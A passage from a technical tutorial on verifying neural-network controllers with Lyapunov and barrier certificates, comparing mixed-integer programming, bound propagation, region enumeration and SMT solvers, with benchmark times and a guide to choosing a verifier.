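| Pendulum with wall | piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 84 | 9 | 124.2 s |

With twice as many binary variables, each round took about 10 times as long for the double integrator and 14 times as long for the pendulum. The regions and the number of quadratic terms also grew, so the added binaries do not account for all of the slowdown. However, the piecewise quadratic function covered the whole reference region. The times are for the listed scale only and exclude the bisection used to find it.

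The final maximum for the double integrator's quadratic function was $-7.1\times10^{-7}$, at a point on the edge of the excluded box where $L$ is about $5.6\times10^{-5}$. So $L$ falls by roughly 1.3% in that step, but the solver has to resolve a difference smaller than one millionth. A larger excluded box would widen the margin, provided that the linear dynamics near the goal still apply throughout it.

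Chen and colleagues also verified the double integrator with a safety layer after the network. This layer replaces the network's control with the nearest one that is within the limits and keeps the next state in the region. The mixed-integer program encodes the optimality conditions of this projection with extra binary variables. With the layer added, the search took 64.5 seconds and certified the whole reference region instead of only a level set inside it. The technique does not extend to systems with several modes, because finding the nearest control is then itself a mixed-integer problem, which has no such optimality conditions.

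### From neural controllers to hybrid systems

*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, by the same team, generalises the method to any closed-loop system with a mixed-integer linear description, including a linear system under model predictive control with no neural network. The Lyapunov function can depend on states up to $k$ steps ahead. Setting $k=0$ gives the quadratic function, and $k=1$ gives the piecewise quadratic one. The verifier needs $k+1$ copies of the dynamics.

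The verifier also stops as soon as it finds a rise of at least $10^{-4}$, since any counterexample is enough for a cut. On the pendulum with $k=1$, this version needed 11 rounds instead of 9 but finished in 90.9 seconds instead of 124.2. The counterexamples were probably less informative on average, as $(1,0)$ was in the example above, but each took less time to find.

The formulation of the dynamics had the largest effect. For one two-state system under model predictive control, the team tried two exact descriptions of the same controller. The explicit description assigns a binary variable to each of the controller's 211 linear pieces. The implicit description encodes the optimality conditions of the controller's optimisation problem and needs only 64 binary variables.

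| Lookahead | Description | Outcome | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ | 211 pieces | no such function exists | 4 | 1.7 s |
| $k=1$ | 211 pieces | no such function exists | 7 | 28.3 s |
| $k=2$ | 211 pieces | function found | 14 | 4,380 s |
| $k=2$ | optimality conditions | function found | 20 | 369 s |

With $k=2$ the verifier has three copies of the dynamics, so the two descriptions need 633 and 192 binary variables, although the products in the objective are the same. An engineer who finds a MIQP slow should therefore look for a smaller description of the dynamics before assuming that the quadratic terms are the cause.

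Semidefinite programming did better on this example. An established method that fits a separate quadratic function to each piece took 38.9 seconds, nearly all of it spent finding which pieces lead to which. It can use functions that are discontinuous between pieces, which the mixed-integer method cannot. On a randomly generated system with four states and 193 pieces, however, the semidefinite program was numerically ill-posed and the solver found no answer. The mixed-integer method with $k=1$ proved stability in 681 seconds.

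### Comparing a network with a trusted controller

For a network trained to imitate a model predictive controller, a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function is the optimal value of the original controller's optimization problem. Schwan and colleagues use this function to verify the network without learning a certificate.

Their simplest test contains no products. It computes the largest difference between the two controllers,

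$$\gamma=\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\|\pi_0(x)-\pi(x)\|_\infty,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the baseline. This is an MILP. If engineers designed the baseline to tolerate any disturbance of its control up to $\hat\gamma$, then $\gamma\le\hat\gamma$ is enough, because the network acts like the baseline with a tolerable disturbance. Near the goal, a linear controller takes over and completes the convergence. For a power converter with two states (current and voltage), the baseline tolerated disturbances of 0.1. A network with two hidden layers of 50 units differed from it by at most 0.073, so it inherits the guarantee.

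However, a network can stabilize a system even if its output is far from the best controller's. Suppose $x_+=x+u$ and each step costs $x^2+u^2$. The best controller is $u=-0.618x$, with total cost $1.618x^2$. A network that computes $u=-1.5x$ differs from it by 8.8 at $x=10$, but it makes the next state $-0.5x$, so the value of $1.618x^2$ falls to a quarter at every step. A test that requires a small difference would reject this network even though it is stabilizing.

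Schwan and colleagues therefore also check the cost directly. Let $J^*(x)$ be the cost of the baseline's best plan from $x$ over a fixed horizon, and $J_\pi(x)$ the cost of the best plan whose first control is $\pi(x)$. Let $\ell(x,u)$ be the cost of one step. Their sufficient condition is

$$J_\pi(x)-J^*(x)\le\ell(x,\pi(x))-\epsilon\|x\|_2^2.$$

To see why this gives a Lyapunov function, take the plan behind $J_\pi(x)$ and drop its first step, which saves $\ell(x,\pi(x))$. Then add one step of a known stabilising linear controller at the end. The terminal cost has to fall by at least the cost of that step, so the addition makes the plan no more expensive. The result is a valid plan from the next state $x_+$, and therefore

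$$J^*(x_+)\le J_\pi(x)-\ell(x,\pi(x))\le J^*(x)-\epsilon\|x\|_2^2.$$

(The formal assumption in the paper omits the minus sign in front of the stage cost. An implementation needs $V_N(x_+)-V_N(x)\le-\ell(x,Kx)$, where $V_N$ is the terminal cost and $K$ the linear controller. The proof uses this version.)

The verifier looks for a violation by minimising

$$J(\text{plan }a)+\ell(x,\pi(x))-J(\text{plan }b)-\epsilon\|x\|_2^2,$$

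where plan $a$ is any valid plan from $x$ and plan $b$ is the best one that starts with $\pi(x)$. The minimisation itself drives the cost of plan $a$ down to $J^*(x)$. Plan $b$ has a minus sign, so the solver would choose the most expensive valid plan unless the constraints forced it to be the best. Only plan $b$ therefore needs optimality conditions and their binaries. Both plans have quadratic costs, with opposite signs, which makes the problem a nonconvex MIQP. A nonnegative minimum proves the condition.

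Another way to remove the inner optimisation is to replace it with its dual problem. This puts products with unbounded multipliers into the objective, and Schwan and colleagues found the resulting problem almost impossible to solve by branch and bound. That is not surprising, because McCormick inequalities need finite bounds on both factors.

Their direct test checks $J^*(x_+)\le J^*(x)-\epsilon\|x\|_2^2$. It uses the same program as the sufficient condition, but takes plan $b$ to be the best plan from $x_+$ and drops the term $\ell(x,\pi(x))$. If no limit on the state or control is active and the terminal cost is the exact cost of the linear controller, the two tests agree because the shortened plan is optimal from $x_+$. When limits are active, a plan better than the shortened one may exist, so the direct test can accept networks that the sufficient condition rejects.

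Neither test shows that the state stays in the tested region, so the guarantee holds only on a level set of $J^*$ inside that region. For the power converter, Schwan and colleagues could compute only a very small level set. With the robust baseline, the guarantee covers the whole region where the baseline works.

On a double integrator, Schwan and colleagues compared the direct test with an earlier method that relies on the size and steepness of the difference between the controllers. To prove convergence to the goal, the earlier method needed a difference below 0.0010, and none of the trained networks achieved this. The direct test verified even very small networks. It failed only on some with a single hidden layer of 8 to 12 units, and they attribute these failures to chance in training.

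They present their solve times only as charts. For small networks, the MILP that computes the largest difference was fastest. For larger ones, both MIQPs were faster, and the sufficient condition was faster than the direct test. Each of the three programs contains the network once and one plan with optimality conditions. With a ten-step horizon, the plan needs 60 binaries for the state and control limits, plus those for its terminal set. The programs therefore have similar numbers of binaries, and in these tests the quadratic objective was not what made a problem slow.

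### Barrier functions and the choice of control

Under control-affine dynamics $\dot x=f_0(x)+g(x)u$, a barrier function $B$ has to satisfy, at every state with $B(x)\le0$,

$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f_0(x)+g(x)u\big)\le-\alpha(B(x))\quad\text{for some }u\in\mathcal U.$$

Substituting a trained policy for $u$, as Li and colleagues do for the Q-function, can make the verifier reject a valid certificate. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem for barrier functions.

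Here the engineer can remove the choice of control exactly, because the condition is linear in $u$. Suppose each control satisfies $|u_i|\le\bar u_i$, and let $g_i(x)$ be column $i$ of $g(x)$. The best choice pushes each control to the limit that lowers $B$ fastest, so a counterexample is a state with $B(x)\le0$ and

$$\nabla B(x)\cdot f_0(x)-\sum_i\bar u_i\,\big|\nabla B(x)\cdot g_i(x)\big|+\alpha(B(x))>0.$$

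For other polyhedral control sets, linear-programming duality gives a similar expression with a few extra nonnegative variables.

This also removes the product $g(x)u$, because the control no longer appears. The engineer can push $f_0(x)$ and each column $g_i(x)$ forward through the certificate's layers, using the same binaries for all of them, so that every product is between a binary and a bounded quantity. The absolute values need no binaries, because they have a negative sign and the solver already makes them as small as the constraints allow. If $f_0$ and $g$ are piecewise linear in the state and $\alpha$ is linear, the search for a counterexample is an MILP. Verifying a particular network policy can be harder, because $g(x)\pi(x)$ multiplies two continuous quantities when $g$ varies with the state.

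The program has one gap. At a kink, several on/off patterns are possible, and it lets each pattern use a different control.

### What goes wrong at a kink

A ReLU has slope 0 on one side of zero and slope 1 on the other. Treating its derivative as a step function gives the correct gradient almost everywhere, and kinks occupy no volume, so random samples will practically never land on one. Zhang and colleagues show with a two-state example that kinks can still make the verdict wrong. With the sign convention used here, the barrier function and dynamics are

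$$B(x)=|x_1|+|x_2|-1,\qquad \dot x_1=x_1+u,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_1+5x_2,$$

with no limit on $u$. Forbidden states lie outside a circle of radius 3, so the diamond $B(x)\le0$ satisfies the constraint.

Wherever the gradient of $B$ exists, its first entry is 1 or $-1$, so the control can make $B$ fall as fast as required and the condition holds. But the control affects only $x_1$. Since $|x_1|\le1$ inside the diamond, $x_2$ grows once it exceeds $\tfrac15$, whatever the control does, and the state eventually leaves the diamond.

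The failure is at the top corner, $(0,1)$. $B$ decreases just to the right of the corner only if $u$ is below about $-5$, and just to the left only if $u$ is above about $5$, so no single control works on both sides. A controller that follows the gradient condition would push the state back and forth across the line $x_1=0$ while $x_2$ rises to $1$.

Whether a mixed-integer program finds this corner depends on how the engineer writes the network. If $|x_1|$ is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, both binaries are free at $x_1=0$. The solver can then switch both units on, which makes the slope in the $x_1$ direction zero, and no control satisfies the condition at that slope. The same function equals $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-x_1$, and a ReLU network can compute the term $-x_1$ on a bounded set with a unit that is always on. This form allows only the slopes 1 and $-1$, and for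 each slope some control satisfies the condition, so the solver finds no counterexample and the engineer has a false proof.

Even with a fixed value for the slope of ReLU at zero, the check can wrongly pass. Let $B(x)=x$, written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let $\dot x=1$, so the state crosses the boundary at $x=0$. If the program sets both ReLU slopes to 0 there, it computes a rate of change of 0 for $B$, and a check of the boundary alone passes.

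For a fixed continuous policy, leaving the binaries free is safe because the program checks the slope of every region adjoining the kink, including the one the state enters. It may raise a false alarm about a region that the state does not enter. Discrete-time conditions avoid the problem because they compare two values of the certificate and contain no gradient.

If the control is free, a cautious rule is to require a single control that works for the slopes of all adjoining regions. This rule comes from the theory of generalised gradients, which replaces the missing gradient at a kink with the set of all averages of the neighbouring gradients. The rule is sound but can reject valid certificates. For example, if $B(x)=x_2-|x_1|$ near the origin, the unsafe states form a wedge that opens upward. Moving from the origin in the direction $(1,0.5)$ is safe, since $x_1$ grows faster than $x_2$.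 The rate of change is $-0.5$ using the slope on the right but $1.5$ using the slope on the left, so the cautious rule forbids the move.

Zhang and colleagues derive a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. For every state on the boundary $B(x)=0$, there must be a linear region that contains $x$ and an admissible control for which

- the motion stays in or enters that region, so every neuron whose input is exactly zero has a nondecreasing input if the region counts it as on, and a nonincreasing one if the region counts it as off;
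- $B$ does not rise along the motion, according to that region's slope.

(They call a neuron unstable when its input is exactly zero, but here it means the input can take either sign on the input set.) The move along $(1,0.5)$ satisfies the condition because it enters the right-hand region, where $B$ falls. The condition correctly fails at the corner of the diamond, because entering the right-hand region requires $u\ge0$ and lowering $B$ there requires $u\le-5$. The left-hand region has the same conflict with the signs reversed. The result no longer depends on how the engineer writes $|x_1|$.

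The controller has to follow the same rule when it runs. At a kink, Zhang and colleagues solve one quadratic program for each adjoining region and apply the solution closest to the originally proposed control. Away from kinks there is only one region, so the method reduces to the usual barrier-function filter. The proof uses a generalisation of Nagumo's theorem, a classical result that a set is invariant if the motion never points out of it at the boundary. Such results also require the closed-loop system to have well-defined trajectories, which an engineer should check if the chosen control jumps from one region to the next.

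### Solving one small problem per linear region

The exact condition is hard to encode as a single mixed-integer program because it requires a suitable region and control to exist at every boundary state. Zhang and colleagues instead list the linear regions and check each one separately.

1. Divide the state space into boxes, and use interval bound propagation and linear relaxation to discard those that cannot contain the boundary $B(x)=0$.
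2. In the remaining boxes, list the on/off patterns that the bounds allow, and keep those whose regions actually meet the boundary.
3. In each region, search for a boundary state where no admissible control stops $B$ from rising.
4. Where regions meet, check the condition for kinks.
5. In each region, also check that no state with $B(x)\le0$ is forbidden.

Inside a region the slope of $B$ is a known vector $p$, so the product of gradient and dynamics has a constant factor. With limits $|u_i|\le\bar u_i$, the search maximises

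$$p\cdot f_0(x)-\sum_i\bar u_i\,|p\cdot g_i(x)|$$

over the part of the boundary in that region. If $f_0$ and $g$ are affine there, this is a linear program. For other dynamics it is a nonlinear program in a handful of state variables. The solver must then bound the true maximum, because a local optimum that looks safe does not prove anything.

The main advantage for systems with nonlinear dynamics is that the solver can work with the original equations, one region at a time, whereas a mixed-integer linear program needs a piecewise linear model of them.

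Checking only the boundary helps most in low dimensions. The earlier network with one hidden layer of 20 units has at most 211 linear regions in the plane. If its safe set is convex, each of the 20 kink lines crosses the boundary at most twice, apart from lines that run along it. The boundary therefore passes through at most 40 regions and has at most 40 kinks. In six dimensions, the network can have up to 60,460 regions, and the boundary is a five-dimensional surface that may cross a large share of them. Points where regions meet add work, because a point where $k$ neurons have zero input can belong to as many as $2^k$ activation patterns.

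Branch and bound can discard thousands of patterns with a single bound, so it does not have to visit every region. This makes the MILP with the control removed a sensible first attempt for piecewise linear dynamics in more than a few dimensions. If it finds no counterexample, the engineer still has to check the kinks on the boundary, or verify a fixed continuous policy with free binaries.

### Encodings and times compared

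The table compares the Lyapunov studies with region enumeration and the product-free design that uses a 1-norm. The times cover different steps. Those for Chen and colleagues and *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* include every round of the search for a certificate, and the 65.7 hours for Dai and colleagues (2021) also include training the networks. Samanipour and Poonawala's method checks Lyapunov functions with one hidden layer.

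| Study | Product | Encoding | Largest system | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | squares of current and later states | nonconvex MIQP | 2 states, 2 modes, 40 ReLUs copied twice | 124 s |
| *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* | squares of current and later states | nonconvex MIQP | 4 states, predictive controller | 681 s |
| Schwan and colleagues, robust baseline | none | MILP | 2 states, 100 ReLUs | charts only |
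| Schwan and colleagues, cost of the plan | squares of planned states and controls | nonconvex MIQP | 2 states, four hidden layers | charts only |
| Samanipour and Poonawala | slope × dynamics | constant slope, one linear program per region | hundreds of regions | seconds |
| Dai and colleagues (2021) | none | MILP | 12 states, 116 hidden units | 65.7 h |

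## When to use another kind of verifier

A mixed-integer solver needs a lot of computation for each box because it solves a linear program that contains every neuron. Bound propagation needs far less computation per box but checks many more boxes. A third kind of verifier, the SMT solver, directly handles formulas with sines, exponentials and products. Bound propagation and SMT solvers are worth considering when the network is large, its activations are smooth, or the dynamics have no exact piecewise linear form.

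### How bound propagation handles a product

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that extends CROWN's linear bounds well beyond ReLU networks. The engineer writes the whole safety condition as a computation graph, where each node performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, a sine or a product. The verifier needs only a linear lower and upper bound for each operation.

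For a product $w=ab$, these bounds are the McCormick inequalities. To find an upper bound on $w$ over a box of inputs, the verifier works backwards from the product:

1. It finds the range of each factor on the box.
2. It chooses one of the two upper McCormick planes, or a weighted average of them.
3. It replaces each factor in that plane with the factor's own linear bound, using the upper bound where the coefficient is positive and the lower bound where it is negative.
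4. It repeats this through the earlier layers until only the inputs remain, and then takes the largest value of the resulting linear expression on the box.

The weights in step 2 matter because bound propagation must use one linear expression for the whole box, while a linear program keeps both planes and uses whichever is lower at each point. In the earlier example, $a=1+x$ and $b=1-x$, and their product has a maximum of 1.

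| Range of $x$ | The two planes | Bound from each plane alone | Bound from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1,1]$ | $2+2x$ and $2-2x$ | 4 and 4 | 2 |
| $[0,1]$ | $2-2x$ and $1$ | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |

Equal weights are best on the full interval, where they match the linear program's bound of 2. On the right half, the constant plane alone gives the exact answer and averaging makes the bound worse. A verifier can therefore tighten its bounds by adjusting the weights on each box, as α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its ReLU bounds.

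One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can run the passes for tens of thousands of boxes at once. This speed is the main reason to accept looser bounds.

### Splitting the inputs or the neurons

If a box's bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box and bounds each part. It can cut the longest side, or the side along which the linear bound varies most. For example, if the bound is $3x_1+0.1x_2$ with $x_1$ in $[-1,1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-5,5]$, it varies by 6 along $x_1$ and by only 1 along $x_2$. The second rule would split $x_1$, although its range is narrower.

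When the factors are smooth functions of the state, halving every side of a small box cuts the McCormick error to about a quarter, but it splits the box into 16 smaller ones for a system with four state variables and 4,096 for a system with twelve.

Splitting inputs can fail completely when the condition contains the gradient of a ReLU certificate. Suppose $V(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$, and $\dot x=-1$, so $V$ falls at a rate of exactly 1. The slope of $V$ is the sum of the two ReLUs' on/off states. On any box with 0 in its interior, however small, each state can be 0 or 1. A verifier that bounds the states separately therefore gets a slope anywhere from 0 to 2, and cannot prove that $V$ falls at a rate of at least 0.5. A cut at exactly $x=0$ would fix this, but in several dimensions axis-aligned cuts usually can't follow the kinks, because the kinks run diagonally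 across the boxes.

The remedy is to split on the sign of a neuron's input, as a mixed-integer solver does. On the half where $x\ge0$, the first ReLU is on. The verifier can use the condition $x\ge0$ to bound the second ReLU's input by adding a nonnegative multiple of $x$:

$$-x\le -x+\beta x,\qquad\beta\ge0.$$

With $\beta=1$ the right-hand side is 0, so the second ReLU is off and the slope is exactly 1. The tutorial attributes this kind of splitting to two extensions, β-CROWN for ReLUs and GenBaB for general nonlinear operations. GenBaB can split the range of a value inside the graph, such as one factor of a product, which is the same idea as spatial branch and bound. Both also optimise multipliers like $\beta$ and can give complete verification without splitting the inputs.

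### Writing a control condition for alpha-beta-CROWN

The verifier accepts only boxes as input sets, but a Lyapunov or barrier condition usually applies inside a level set of the certificate. Checking the condition on the whole surrounding box would reject many valid certificates. Li, Zhong and colleagues instead turn the restriction into an "or". For a discrete-time system with next state $x_+$, a positive definite Lyapunov function $L$, a box $\mathcal B$ and a level $\rho$, the verifier has to prove for every $x\in\mathcal B$ that

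$$\big(L(x_+)\le(1-\kappa)L(x)\ \text{ and }\ x_+\in\mathcal B\big)\quad\text{or}\quad L(x)\ge\rho.$$

The requirement $x_+\in\mathcal B$ is necessary because nothing is known about $L$ outside the box. Without it, the state could jump out of the box to where $L$ is small. If the statement holds, every trajectory that starts in the box with $L<\rho$ stays there and converges to the goal.

To handle the "or", the verifier bounds every alternative on each small box and can discard the box once one alternative holds throughout it. If the decrease condition fails just outside the level $\rho$, some boxes that cross the level need extra splitting because neither alternative holds on the whole box.

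For a continuous-time condition, the tool adds the steps of the gradient computation to the graph and bounds them like any other operation, so the engineer needs no special encoding for the product of gradient and dynamics. As in the mixed-integer searches for Lyapunov functions, the condition excludes a small region around the goal, here a level set. A further check ensures that the motion does not leave through the faces of the box.

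A typical run starts with a gradient search for counterexamples. If this finds none, the verifier tries a single pass of bound propagation over the whole box and begins splitting only if that fails. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and "unknown" usually means time ran out.

According to the tutorial, mixed-integer and SMT methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, and mixed-integer methods are limited to fairly shallow piecewise linear networks. The evidence for this is thin, since the tutorial gives no solve times against either alternative and was written partly by the verifier's developers. Its only speed comparison is between networks trained in different ways. Because the verifier's bounds are differentiable, an engineer can put them in the training loss and train the network to satisfy the verified bound itself. On a 2D quadrotor, a model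 trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

### Verifiers for barrier functions

Three recent methods bound the product $\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x,u)$ specifically for barrier functions. All three linearise the dynamics on each small region and add a rigorous bound on the error, so the proof can cover the original equations. They differ mainly in how they bound the gradient.

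Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, treat ReLU certificates. On a given box, each entry $g$ of the gradient lies between two constants, $\underline g$ and $\overline g$, and the matching entry $r$ of the dynamics has linear bounds in $x$. When $r$ is itself linear, the product satisfies

$$gr\le\overline g\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r)-\underline g\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-r).$$

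The right-hand side is a small ReLU network, so an ordinary neural network verifier can check the sum of all such terms. This keeps the relation between the terms, which interval arithmetic loses. For example, if two gradient entries both range over $[0,1]$ and the dynamics are $x$ and $-x$ on $[-1,1]$, interval arithmetic bounds the sum of the products by 2. The formula gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$, which is at most 1.

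In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) allow smooth activations such as tanh. The gradient is then a product of one matrix per layer. They apply the McCormick inequalities at each multiplication, always with equal weights, and again when they multiply the gradient by the dynamics. They use simplices (triangles in two dimensions) instead of boxes and cut the longest edge, because the barrier condition couples several states and cuts along the axes are less effective.

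Their method also covers the choice of control, and anyone who reimplements it should check that the bound on the control term holds across the whole region. Suppose the control changes $\dot B$ by $vu$, where $u$ can be anything from $-1$ to 1 and $v$ ranges over $[-1,1]$ on the region. The best control lowers $\dot B$ by 1 when $v=\pm 1$ but has no effect when $v=0$, so a bound for the whole region can't assume any reduction.

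They compared the method with dReal, an SMT solver, on identical tanh networks. The number of regions includes those that the method later split.

| Benchmark | Hidden layers | Time | Regions | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timeout |
| Darboux | 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timeout |
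| 2D control | 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | not run |
| Cart-pole | 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not run |

The method verified every certificate completely, and it was 383 and 312 times faster than dReal in the two cases that dReal finished. It used a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory. A larger network makes each region slower to check, but the number of regions can affect the total time more. The cart-pole's network has the same hidden layers as Barrier 2's, yet it needed about 2,100 times as many regions.

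*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LightCROWN, which improves the bounds on the derivative of tanh by using its exact range on an interval instead of a general linear relaxation. The derivative, $1-\tanh^2$, is largest at zero and falls on both sides, so its range follows from its values at the endpoints and, if the interval contains zero, at zero. On $[-0.5,1]$, for example, the range is from 0.42 to 1.

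This paper and that of Hu and colleagues both divide the state space into a grid and keep the boxes that contain the boundary $B(x)=0$. Their main tables report the share of those boxes verified, not complete proofs.

| Method | System | Hidden layers | Boxes verified | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | car, 3 states | 16, 64, 16 | 70–78% | 45–75% |
| Hu and colleagues | quadrotor, 6 states | 16, 64, 16 | 34–48% | 29–35% |
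| LightCROWN | pendulum, 2 states | 6 | 91–99% | 91–99% |
| LightCROWN | car, 3 states | 64 | 42–91% | 43–76% |
| LightCROWN | quadrotor, 6 states | 8 | 13–93% | 13–49% |

The ranges cover different training methods and different values of $\alpha$, the constant in the barrier condition. Hu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier branch-and-bound method that uses interval arithmetic, and LightCROWN was compared with a general version of CROWN. LightCROWN's best result was on the quadrotor after adversarial training, where it verified 92.8% of the boxes in 903 seconds, while the general version verified 37.5% in 1,503 seconds.

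A certificate with 92.8% of its boundary boxes verified is still unproved, but further splitting can verify the remaining boxes. When Hu and colleagues removed the limit on splitting for the three-state car, they verified 100% of the boxes. Their method was faster than the baseline on small networks, but the baseline's simpler interval calculations were sometimes faster on large ones.

For the car with regular training and $\alpha=0.1$, LightCROWN verified 47.9% of the boxes and CROWN verified 50.5%. This is puzzling because, according to the paper, LightCROWN's gradient bounds are never looser than CROWN's, so it should verify every box that CROWN does. The reason may be that an exact range for each derivative discards how the derivative varies with the state, which a linear bound partly keeps. An engineer can run both methods and accept any box that either one verifies.

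Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 had an even larger effect, cutting LightCROWN's share on the regularly trained quadrotor from 71.2% to 13.2%. The term $\alpha B(x)$ vanishes on the boundary because $B(x)=0$ there, but a box around the boundary also contains states with $B(x)>0$, where the term makes the condition harder to prove. The sensible setting is $\alpha=0$ for a boundary check whose only purpose is forward invariance.

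LightCROWN's method for finding the boundary is also unsound, because it discards a grid box if $B$ has the same sign at every corner. For example, $B(x)=|x|-0.3$ is positive at both ends of the box $[-1,1]$ but is zero at two points inside it. Bounding $B$ over the whole box, and discarding the box only if the bounds exclude zero, avoids this problem. LightCROWN also returns "UNSAFE" whenever a box is still undecided at the splitting limit, so that answer does not necessarily mean the safety condition is violated.

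### SMT solvers and δ-complete answers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that satisfy a logical formula made of equations and inequalities. For verification, this formula is the negated safety condition. The formula can include a tanh network exactly as written, along with the sines and products in the dynamics.

If the formula contains only polynomials and ReLUs, an algorithm can in principle always decide whether a solution exists, although it may take far too long. Once the formula can contain functions such as the sine, no algorithm can decide every case. dReal gets around this by allowing a small error $\delta>0$, which the user chooses. On a bounded set of inputs it gives one of two answers:

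- **"unsat"** means that the exact formula has no solution, so the safety condition holds.
- **"δ-sat"** means that a solution exists if every constraint may be off by up to $\delta$. It may or may not be a real counterexample.

A solver is δ-complete if it always gives one of these answers and is right in this sense. The allowed error doesn't affect "unsat" answers, so a proof based on one is as strong as any other, apart from bugs and rounding errors.

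The product $(1+x)(1-x)$ on $[-1,1]$ shows the effect of $\delta$. To prove that the product never exceeds 1.5, the solver searches for an $x$ where it does. With $\delta=0.001$, the loosened constraint requires a product above 1.499. No such $x$ exists, so the solver must answer "unsat". If the bound to prove is 1 instead, the loosened constraint requires a product above 0.999, which $x=0$ satisfies. The solver may then answer "δ-sat" even though the bound holds. A smaller $\delta$ doesn't help, because the product equals 1 at $x=0$. As in spatial branch and bound, the condition must hold with a margin.

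Judging by dReal's times in the comparison by Vertovec and colleagues, SMT solvers are best for networks smaller than the ones tested there, with perhaps a few dozen smooth units and two or three states. Their advantage is that the engineer doesn't have to derive a relaxation or approximate the dynamics. An engineer who already has a dReal script can also try it in alpha-beta-CROWN by changing only the import line, because the interfaces are compatible.

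### Does a mixed-integer solver still win on small certificates?

None of these three barrier-function studies runs a mixed-integer solver on the same certificate, so their methods can only be compared with mixed-integer programming indirectly. The mixed-integer results for small networks are strong. Yang and colleagues proved forward invariance for a six-state robot arm in 5.5 seconds, with up to 192 hidden ReLUs in the program. Hu and colleagues verified fewer than half of the boundary boxes for their six-state quadrotor.

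But the robot arm had linear dynamics, a discrete-time condition without a gradient, and a network trained to have few linear pieces. The quadrotor's dynamics were nonlinear, and its condition multiplied them by the gradient.

The cart-pole gives a closer comparison. Yang and colleagues' final mixed-integer proof took 171.5 seconds, and the proof by Vertovec and colleagues took 2,147 seconds. The mixed-integer problem was again easier, because the hidden layers were half as wide and there was no gradient. The mixed-integer proof also covered only a learned model of the cart-pole, whereas Vertovec and colleagues' proof accounted for the linearisation error in the dynamics.

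For a small ReLU certificate with piecewise linear dynamics, a mixed-integer solver is the best first choice. It handles kinks exactly and splits only where a neuron or product requires it. Its advantage is much less certain when the condition contains products of continuous variables, because the robot arm and cart-pole programs had no such products. For smooth activations or strongly nonlinear dynamics, the evidence favors bound propagation, at least over SMT solvers.

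The two approaches also work well together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest verifying most boxes with their fast method and the difficult ones with an exact solver, which can be a mixed-integer solver if the network uses ReLUs. The boxes that reach the exact solver are already small, so many neurons are stable and the factors have narrow ranges. A method that verifies 93% of the boxes is very useful here, even though it does not complete the proof by itself.

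### Choosing a verifier

The limits in this table are rough guides based on the problem sizes in the studies above and in earlier sections. "Hidden units" includes the units in every copy of a network in the condition.

| States | Hidden units | Activation | Hardest product | Complete answer? | Start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 6 | up to about 200 | ReLU | none, or binary × bounded | yes | MILP |
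| up to 4 | up to about 250 | ReLU | continuous × continuous | yes, to a tolerance | nonconvex MIQP or MIQCP |
| 2 or 3 | a few dozen | ReLU | gradient × nonlinear dynamics | yes, if the solver for each region is global | region enumeration |
| 2 or 3 | a few dozen | tanh, sigmoid | any | yes, up to $\delta$ | SMT solver |
| up to 4 | 100 to 500 | tanh, sigmoid | gradient × dynamics | only with a margin | bound propagation, splitting the state space |
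| up to 6 | several hundred | ReLU | any | "unknown" is acceptable | alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting neurons near kinks |
| more than 6 | any | any | continuous × continuous | unlikely in practice | a certificate without such products |

The table omits semidefinite relaxations because they take too long to solve on thousands of boxes, though they can help when one tight bound would be enough. If two rows fit the problem, the engineer can try each method for a few minutes on a small part of the state space near the certificate's boundary, where the condition is usually hardest to prove.

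## Checking that the verdict can be trusted

A mixed-integer solver uses rounded arithmetic and accepts solutions that violate constraints slightly, so its "safe" verdict can be wrong about the mixed-integer program it was given. Even a correct verdict applies only to the model that the engineer encoded, and the machine may still be unsafe if it behaves differently from that model.

### What each solver status proves

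Suppose the program maximises the violation of a condition, so that the condition holds if the maximum is negative. During the search, the solver tracks the largest violation it has found so far and an upper bound on every possible violation. If the largest violation found is positive, there is a counterexample, but only a negative upper bound proves the condition.

An unfinished run can still prove the safety condition. If the solver reaches its time limit with an upper bound of $-0.02$ on the violation, the condition holds up to the solver's tolerances, even though the exact maximum is unknown. If the largest violation found is $-0.1$ and the upper bound is $0.3$, the run is inconclusive. A search without an objective has no such bound, so it is always inconclusive if it reaches the time limit without a solution. This is a good reason to include the objective when a proof may not finish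 in time.

The upper bound also matters after a finished run. "Optimal" means only that the largest violation found and the upper bound agree to within a gap the user allows. With a gap of 0.01 and a largest violation of $-0.005$, the upper bound could be $0.005$, and the condition would remain unproved.

The table translates the main codes in Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* into verdicts.

| Status | Search without an objective | Maximising the violation |
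|---|---|---|
| INFEASIBLE | the condition holds | no state satisfies the other constraints; look for an error |
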